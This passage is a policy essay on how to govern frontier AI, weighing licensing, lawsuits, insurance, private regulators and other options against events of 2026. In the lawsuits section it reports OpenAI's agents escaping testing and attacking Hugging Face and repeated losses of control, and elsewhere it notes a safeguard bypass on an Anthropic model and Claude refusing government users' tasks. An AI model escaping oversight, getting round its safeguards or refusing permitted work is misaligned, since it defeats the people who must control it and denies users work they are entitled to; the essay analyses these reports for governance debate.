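A licence for AI models could follow either pattern. If a law lists the tests a model must pass and obliges an agency to license any model that passes, a developer can run the tests itself and know the answer before applying. If the law instead lets a minister refuse any model that is "contrary to the public interest", the developer has to find out what the minister wants. Hayek's objection to discretion is much stronger against the second law than the first.

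Rules can be oppressive even when developers know them in advance. In China, every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register before its release, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. These rules include controls on what a model may output.

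Rules are also hard to write for dangers that nobody has foreseen, so most governments keep some emergency powers. Hayek accepted such powers in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), although he thought emergencies had always been the pretext for eroding liberty. He proposed that the body that declares an emergency should never gain power from it.

### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that state powers taken in a crisis shrink only partly when the crisis ends. He called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

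1. A war or a slump leads the public to demand action.
2. The government takes new powers. It often prefers controls to taxes, because people notice the cost of a control less.
3. Officials and businesses come to depend on the new powers, courts approve some of them, and voters get used to them.
4. The government gives up some of the powers after the crisis but keeps the rest, so the next crisis starts from a higher level.

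One of his cases is the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany. One section let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. The war ended a year later, but the section stayed in force. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. Congress approved three days later and extended the power to any national emergency a president declared. In April Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand over most of their gold, and they could not freely own gold bars again until the end of 1974.

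In 1977, Congress confined the 1917 act to wartime and passed another act for peacetime emergencies. When the ordinary law on export controls lapsed in 2001, President Bush kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency under the 1977 act. His successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Officials probably used that law against an AI company in June 2026.

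Critics reply that many emergency powers disappear. The American government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920, and it abandoned most of its wartime price controls in 1946. Crises also cannot fully explain big government, as Higgs accepted. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, but its public spending became among the highest in the world.

Spending figures can also exaggerate the ratchet. American federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion in the 1920s. But about half of that $3 billion went to veterans and interest on the war debt, which is little evidence that officials wanted more power. A power that outlasts a crisis may also be worth keeping. Congress created federal deposit insurance in response to the banking crisis of 1933, and it has prevented a great many bank runs.

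Encryption is a closer precedent for AI. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, programmers challenged the controls in court, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Governments can evidently give up control over a technology when a well-organised industry wants them to.

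### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big fight of 2026 between the American government and an AI company began over a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that act without human control.

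According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

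At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, the Californian court ruled for the company on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

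| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Its reason for acting | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No more than any other AI model whose workings are opaque | Yes, because its restrictions might stop it working when needed |
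| Fairness of the procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to reply |

Both rulings can stand, because they concern different laws, but they give conflicting accounts of the Pentagon's motive. The Californian judge noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told it "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The appeals court gave more weight to Claude's refusals to do tasks for government users, and to a dispute about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. At least one agency that met such refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The Californian court found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its contract by technical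 means.

The Pentagon's position is stronger if it is seen as a customer. An army can reasonably reject a supplier that forbids something the army wants to do, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI. But a customer who rejects a supplier doesn't normally forbid others to buy from it. If both rulings survive, the government can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it can't punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

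*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the Washington ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act defines this as the risk that somebody may "sabotage" a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. That sounds like a hidden flaw planted by a foreign spy, whereas Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not permit. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

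Conservatives split over the case, as they have over the rest of AI policy. Joel Thayer, who thinks trusting the market on AI isn't conservative, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed one supporting Anthropic, as did the American Civil Liberties Union.

### From a cancelled signing to an unpublished framework

While the lawsuits went on, the administration was deciding how to oversee new models. Of its main steps between May and September, only the export controls clearly forced a company to do anything.

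| Date | Step | Legal authority | What the public was not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of a draft order | None needed | |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The president's power to direct agencies | The tests that decide which models it covers |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The government's legal reasoning, at least at first |
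| 26 June | Restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A request, with no law cited | The standard the model had to meet |
| 4 August | Framework for reviewing new models | Executive Order 14409, for companies that volunteer | The whole text |
| 29 September | Safety accord with six companies, and an order renaming AI | None for the accord, and the power to direct agencies for the order | |

The May draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Technology executives were due to attend the signing in the Oval Office. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing because he disliked the text, and told journalists that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),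 adds that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

Trump signed a milder version without ceremony on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the 90 days to 30. It directed officials to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily let the government examine those models and help choose which outsiders got early access.

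The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had contained the same assurance, according to Tech Policy Press. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system is weak because a developer with a dangerous model can decline to take part.

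Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed what could happen to a company that declined a request. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as requiring American approval before foreigners could use the models, which made it a kind of licensing requirement.

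The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explains the likely legal basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without consulting anyone. It had used such letters to stop chip sales to China but had never restricted access to an AI model.

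Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, still found this authority plausible. He was less sure that it reached people who use a model over the internet, since the model's weights never leave the company's computers. The House of Representatives evidently had the same doubt, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said a trusted partner of both had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been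 right about the company.

The government reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser think it did lasting harm, because foreign customers had learned that they could lose access to American models overnight. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that no border could cut anyone off from it. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the ban could have influenced only the timing of the release and the advertising.

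OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

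A 12-day delay costs AI developers more than its length suggests, though it is trivial beside the 27 months that drug companies once waited for approval. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), Dean Ball explains that developers recover much of the huge cost of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 12-day delay takes up a tenth of it.

On 4 August the leading companies went to the White House and agreed to the review framework that the June order had called for. The government had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the matter in *The Many Open Questions*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it is said to cover closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either term.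 It apparently leaves out models with published weights, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved, and only a handful of companies were at the meeting to hear the terms.

This is very different from Hayek's highway code. A small developer cannot obey, challenge or plan around a rule it has not seen. There may be a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a company could train its model to pass them and a criminal could learn from them. But that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the appeal procedure, if there is one.

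Trump returned to persuasion on 29 September, when he signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

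On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave the government no new power over anyone outside it. Agencies were to keep using the existing legal definition, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

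Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies would decide the scope of their own oversight. It is also unclear how freely the companies signed, because in June the Trump administration had taken one company's best models off the market and persuaded another to hold one back.

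### Two readings of the same summer

A sceptic would see this as typical of discretionary power. Officials promised not to create a licence, acquired something very like one within weeks, and used it first against a company they had publicly insulted. Thierer, who had spent years opposing President Biden's AI policy, complained to Nolan's magazine of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than Biden's. Sceptics would therefore leave officials with as little power over AI as possible.

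The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, agrees with Thierer about the problem but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the president could take control because Congress had written no law for frontier models. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar proposal shortly before the June letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that outside testers found too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

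A sceptic can reply that officials did have laws, and stretched them. The Pentagon used two procurement acts, and the Commerce Department probably used an export law. Officials might stretch a new act in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce, whose department sent the June letter, suspend a model.

But some of the laws worked less badly than others. The procurement acts required officials to make written findings and allowed a company to go to court, so Anthropic won one case and got a reasoned judgment in the other. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the officials who had shut it down. This supports the view that the details of a law can restrain officials, though a company that wins in court after six months may have lost many of its customers by then.

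The evidence of favouritism is suggestive but not conclusive. Officials singled out Anthropic in June, although other models reportedly had comparable abilities. But two weeks later they also held back OpenAI's model, which is hard to explain as revenge on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its worst examples of abuse are hypothetical, such as giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

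The government has not kept frontier AI for itself so far, either. It and its chosen partners had GPT-5.6 for 12 days before the public did. But the public is unlikely to detect abuse while the government keeps the rules and the list of partners secret.

### Ball's case for setting the limits first

Ball published "Before Leviathan Wakes" in Hyperdimensional about a month before the June letter. The title refers to the sea monster that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the all-powerful state. Ball calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy", but he argues that people who distrust the state should help write its rules on catastrophic AI risk.

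Ball argues that national defence is a main purpose of the state, so no government will ignore a model that could disable hospitals and power stations. Once the security agencies understand what such models can do, he expects them to try to control the technology and reserve it for people they trust. He considers this "the ultimate dystopia", because it would give the government a new means of tyranny and deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. Many libertarians respond by denying that the risks exist. Ball thinks this will delay the agencies only a little, and that they will then define their role without input from libertarians.

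Ball therefore wants sceptics to offer the state a narrow role early, while they can still set its limits. He borrows a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, who called for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that make people somewhat safer and give governments some control but not too much. In Ball's version, private bodies would stand between the government and the developers.

The events of June seem to support his prediction that the state would get involved, though this was easier to predict because the Pentagon had already acted against Anthropic when he wrote. They are weaker evidence for his remedy, because nobody knows whether a narrow law would have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its letter.

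Libertarians object that Ball concedes too much. Once they agree that officials may supervise frontier models for one purpose, they will find it harder to refuse the next. Congress can't bind a later Congress, so the narrow limits may not outlast the first disaster, while the agency and its staff probably will. Higgs's history of the 1917 act illustrates this risk. One reader commented under Ball's essay that reviewing models before any catastrophe would itself invite the security agencies to take over.

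The disagreement depends on how a narrow law would change the chance of a wider takeover. Suppose the law would certainly take away 10 units of liberty and a takeover would take away 100. If the law cut the chance of a takeover from 40 to 20 per cent, it would save 20 units on average, and a libertarian should support it. If it cut the chance only to 35 per cent, it would save 5 units on average and not be worth passing. If it raised the chance by giving the agencies powers they could later expand, it would add to the expected loss of liberty. Ball and his critics could therefore share the same values and still disagree about the law.

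Ball went to work for OpenAI in 2026, so he now has a financial interest in how governments treat companies like it. This gives public-choice economists another reason to look closely at his advice, since a large developer might prefer predictable oversight by private bodies to abrupt government intervention. Ball had already dismissed the suspicion that he was secretly pursuing regulatory capture, and his new job doesn't make his argument any better or worse.

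His critics also face a difficulty, because rejecting new AI laws would leave existing laws in place. The Commerce Department did not need an AI law to shut down Fable 5. A libertarian who wants to keep the state away from frontier models would have to persuade Congress to narrow the export laws, but the House voted in January to widen them.

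## What do sceptics propose instead of licensing?

Most sceptics accept that something other than a licence should make AI developers careful. The alternatives range from ordinary lawsuits to promises by the companies. Some of the best-developed proposals come from people who are not sceptics but also worry about giving officials too much power too soon.

### Lawsuits

Lawsuits are the usual answer to the knowledge problem, because a court has to understand only one accident, after it has happened. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that locks a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. It must prove that:

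- the developer owed it a duty of care
- the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have
- this carelessness caused the attack
- the hospital suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Causation would probably be the hardest element to prove. The developer will argue that the criminal could have used another model, and that the decision to attack was the criminal's own. Under product liability, the hospital could try to prove a defect instead of carelessness, but courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

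Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that lawsuits are a suitable remedy for many harms from AI but not for misuse by a developer's customers. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, can't sue the phone company. He also expects lawyers to pursue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran partly on a model made by Anthropic, so Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a victim of Manus to sue, even if the start-up was to blame. Lawyers' fees and other costs also take about half of what American defendants pay.

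The telephone comparison helps sceptics less than it looks, because a chatbot may write the swindler's words rather than just carry them as a phone line does. Ball also concedes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

He accepts that a developer should probably pay if a model escapes during testing and defrauds strangers. He wrote this the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California is now testing a similar idea in court. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a condition that harms a whole community. Bonta does not have to prove how much any one victim lost.

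California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

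*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently. In 2020 a California judge found about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and fined it $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million.

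An injunction could matter more than the fine. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, a judge with no special knowledge of AI may decide how one company tests its models, while its rivals carry on as before. Ball had warned that judges and juries might write the first serious rules for AI in this way.

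The case also shows how much a lawsuit depends on the defendant's records. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages. A small firm whose website an agent has damaged would have less power than he has to demand records, and might never learn which company's agent did it. State transparency laws could therefore make lawsuits more effective.

Lawsuits also leave companies facing different demands from different states. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, and courts in different states may order different remedies. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida's claims include negligence and product liability. Campaigners can also sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*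 (2026), brought with three other groups against five leading developers, says the developers "must be stopped", which goes further than any American legislature has gone.

### Insurance

Insurance can turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. If a policy covers $500 million of damage by a developer's agents, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2 per cent a year, the premium will be at least $10 million. If the developer can halve that chance by spending $3 million on better isolation, its premium falls by $5 million, so it spends the money. The insurer must be able to tell good isolation from bad, but unlike a government inspector, it has its own money at stake.

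Insurance works well when losses are frequent and separate. If a thousand businesses use AI agents and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year, claims will average $100 million a year, and they will rarely exceed $200 million if the failures are unrelated. But if all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve.

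The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem since 1957. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all the operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a reason to worry about carelessness at the others. The law limits the industry's liability to that total, which is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Fukushima. If five AI companies promised $20 billion each, they would cover 2 per cent of the damage from Ball's hypothetical $5 trillion attack.

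Insurers may also refuse to sell any cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American courts' awards became so unpredictable that vaccine and aeroplane makers, day-care centres and even towns struggled to buy insurance. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund. If the law required full cover and nobody sold it, the requirement would amount to a ban. An underwriter could then block a model as effectively as a licensing official could, without having to give reasons.

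### Private regulators

Ball's own proposal keeps the government one step away from the developers.

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose a regulator, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year, or it may stay out altogether.
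4. Nobody can bring a tort claim (a suit for damages) against a certified developer for harm that other people do by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully or is grossly negligent, or if its regulator withdraws the certificate.
6. The commission regularly reviews the private regulators. If it finds one negligent and revokes its licence, all of that regulator's developers lose their protection.

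The scheme answers several sceptical complaints. Competing regulators can try different methods, so no official has to know the best one in advance. The commission has no general power to write rules for AI. A start-up that ignores the scheme is no worse off than it is now. The protection would not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes models that escape their own developer.

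The drawback is that victims of misuse lose their right to sue. A developer that could not pay the damages for a vast loss already has too little reason to prevent one, and immunity from lawsuits weakens that reason further. The private regulator's standards must then do almost all the work of making developers careful. Ball suggests that the protection could stop at, say, $500 million of damage. That would give developers more reason to prevent catastrophes, but they might not join a scheme that left them exposed to the largest claims.

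Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would make participation compulsory. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they want the government to set a result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving the result. Hadfield and Clark worry that when industry bodies write technical standards, they also settle questions of value that voters should decide. Ball leaves more of those questions to the private regulators.

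Officials can judge how well a regulator prevents fraud by counting fraudulent transactions, but they have nothing to count when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a lax one have a 1 per cent chance. After five years the lax regulator still has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record. Developers would have been paying for the easier audit all that time, and officials could not have told from the results.

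Credit rating agencies made this mistake before 2008. American officials had relied on approved agencies since 1975 to judge how risky a bond was, and many investors could buy only bonds with high grades. The banks that created the bonds paid for the grades and could switch to another agency. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave its top grade to thirty mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given that grade that year were later downgraded.

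The rating agencies had a government privilege to lose and reputations to protect, and Ball hopes the same two pressures will keep private regulators honest. His collective penalty is an improvement, because a bank that shopped for an easy grade lost nothing when the agency misjudged someone else's bonds. But so much of the financial system relied on the agencies that officials could hardly withdraw that privilege from any of them. If a single private regulator certified the three largest AI developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose all three to lawsuits. The developers would know that the commission might hesitate to revoke it for that reason.

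Changing who pays the regulators would help. Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods since 1894, was first funded by fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. A government could also assign regulators to developers by lot. But as Winter and Bullock point out, both private schemes still depend on a capable government office to judge whether the regulators are any good.

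### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball has also proposed a different answer to the problems with compute thresholds. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large developers, whatever models they make. Their sample definition covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

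Officials can measure spending more easily than they can define what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a count of computation should include failed runs, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because developers could avoid it by not testing for those abilities.

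Some dangers also have little to do with any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a spy stealing a training method. American law similarly regulates banks as companies, since a bank's failings can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Company-level rules could also have covered OpenAI's internal tests in July, which an inspection before release would have missed.

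A company might split itself into smaller ones to stay below the $1 billion spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they do in banking and labour law, and that a split would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They are more worried that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less, and they admit they have no very good answer to that.

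The proposal specifies which companies are regulated but not what they must do, which could range from publishing a report to undergoing inspections as strict as a nuclear plant's. A libertarian could support the threshold for regulation and oppose every duty a legislature attached to it. A short list of regulated companies also makes capture and favouritism easier. The same few firms will meet the same officials for years, and a government that dislikes a company could choose a threshold that includes it and excludes its rivals.

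### Hardening the targets

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations will take longer to change, which would leave some time to prepare.

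Applied to AI, Wildavsky's strategy of resilience includes screening DNA orders, repairing software and keeping backups. It has a great advantage over licensing because it works equally well against American, Chinese and stolen models, so nobody needs to predict which model a criminal will use.

Resilience is less reliable where one failure is enough to cause widespread harm. If each of a hundred hospitals has a 95 per cent chance of repairing a software flaw in time, the chance that all of them will is only 0.6 per cent, but on average only five will be open to attack. If a hundred laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of letting a contagious virus escape, however, an outbreak is almost certain. Resilience then depends on vaccines and early detection, which take much longer to develop than a software repair.

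Someone also has to pay for better security. A small water company gains only part of the benefit of its own security, so it will spend too little, for much the same reason as an AI developer. Governments can subsidise the work or require it. Subsidies invite rent-seeking by security firms, while requirements move the burden of regulation from a few rich developers to thousands of hospitals and utilities. Defenders will also need good AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour massive spending on resilience if dangerous abilities spread, expect the most advanced models to be especially useful for defence, so a law that held back those models could weaken defence.

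### Preparing without acting

Winter and Bullock want governments to become able to regulate AI before they decide whether to do so. They call this strategy "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions: AI may transform the world within ten years, nobody knows how, the state will get involved if that happens, and officials need years to build the necessary expertise.

They would therefore have the government collect information, test models, hire experts and help companies protect their secrets. They would also protect more whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, while a federal bill would cover reports of any serious danger, even if nobody had broken a law. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent officials an email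 every few months.

A well-staffed public laboratory would answer the complaint that officials know too little. In June, the administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. A laboratory that both trusted might have settled the disagreement before anyone shut the model down.

Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount, more than most sceptics would, and argue that even a 95 per cent chance of wasting it would be acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much good the money would do if it weren't wasted. A $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of lowering the risk of a $5 trillion disaster by 1 percentage point is worth $2.5 billion on average, which is less than it costs. Winter and Bullock think far more than $5 trillion is at stake, but they still need a rough estimate of how much the spending would reduce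 the risk.

A libertarian will also suspect that an agency with expert staff and a large budget will look for something to regulate. Winter and Bullock take this seriously. They left wider emergency powers off their list, partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI that refuses illegal orders. But they rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. Less than two months after they published, the administration itself was pressuring AI companies, so White House supervision looks like a weak safeguard.

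They also want to let agencies update definitions such as "frontier model" without a new law. This would keep rules current, but it would reduce the certainty that Hayek wanted from rules announced in advance.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This is the most direct answer to the ratchet effect because it changes who benefits from deadlock. Opponents of an American law normally need both houses of Congress, and usually the president, to repeal it, whereas under a sunset clause its supporters need the same approval to keep it in force.

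Legislators can still renew an expiring law out of habit or fear. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. But the federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, and Congress has never restored it. Each expiry date also gives lobbyists another chance to seek favours.

For AI, the main danger of an expiry date is that a useful rule could lapse while Congress is deadlocked, just as models become more dangerous. Winter and Bullock mention a rule that takes effect only when something specified happens, such as a model passing a certain test. A legislature could combine this with an expiry date, so that a power to suspend models began when a test gave a dangerous result and ended after two years. It would have to choose the test carefully, because an official who wanted the power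 might otherwise choose one that models pass easily.

### Voluntary restraint

Companies can also accept limits that no law imposes. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies has no penalties, but some developers have since let outsiders watch them more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

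This is a large improvement on the six days METR's investigators spent at OpenAI after the July attack. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. The AI evaluators can warn the public, which may be enough to embarrass a company, but they can't stop a training run.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers of a critical statement in November held this decision against the company. A promise gives the public little protection if a company can drop it when it becomes a burden, though a sceptic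 might say that circumstances had changed and a company should be free to learn.

Nine months later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models do what their developers intend). Smaller experiments would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

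That is roughly a twentieth of the time Anthropic gave up. One company can do little to slow a race while its rivals keep running, which is the problem supporters of compulsory rules point to. But the estimate leaves out what Anthropic might do with the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than a few days.

### Four tests

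The table compares the options by what knowledge they require, how easily companies could manipulate them, how much discretion they leave officials, and whether they protect people from harm that no company could pay for.

| Option | Information needed | Risk of capture | State discretion | Protection against unpayable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The facts of one accident, many of them held by the defendant | Low | Moderate, since a judge may rewrite a company's practices | Weak |
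| Insurance | The odds and size of losses | Low to moderate | Low, unless cover is compulsory | Weak above the limit of the policy |
| Ball's private regulators | Enough to judge the regulators | High if developers pay and can switch | Low | Depends on the standards, since victims of misuse cannot sue |
| Regulatory markets | Results that officials can measure | High if developers pay and can switch | Moderate | Weak for disasters too rare to measure |
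| Entity-based rules | Companies' spending, plus whatever the duties require | Moderate to high | Depends on the duties | Depends on the duties |
| Resilience | Where the targets are weak | Moderate, mainly from contractors | Low for subsidies, higher for mandates | Good against cyberattacks, weaker against pandemics |
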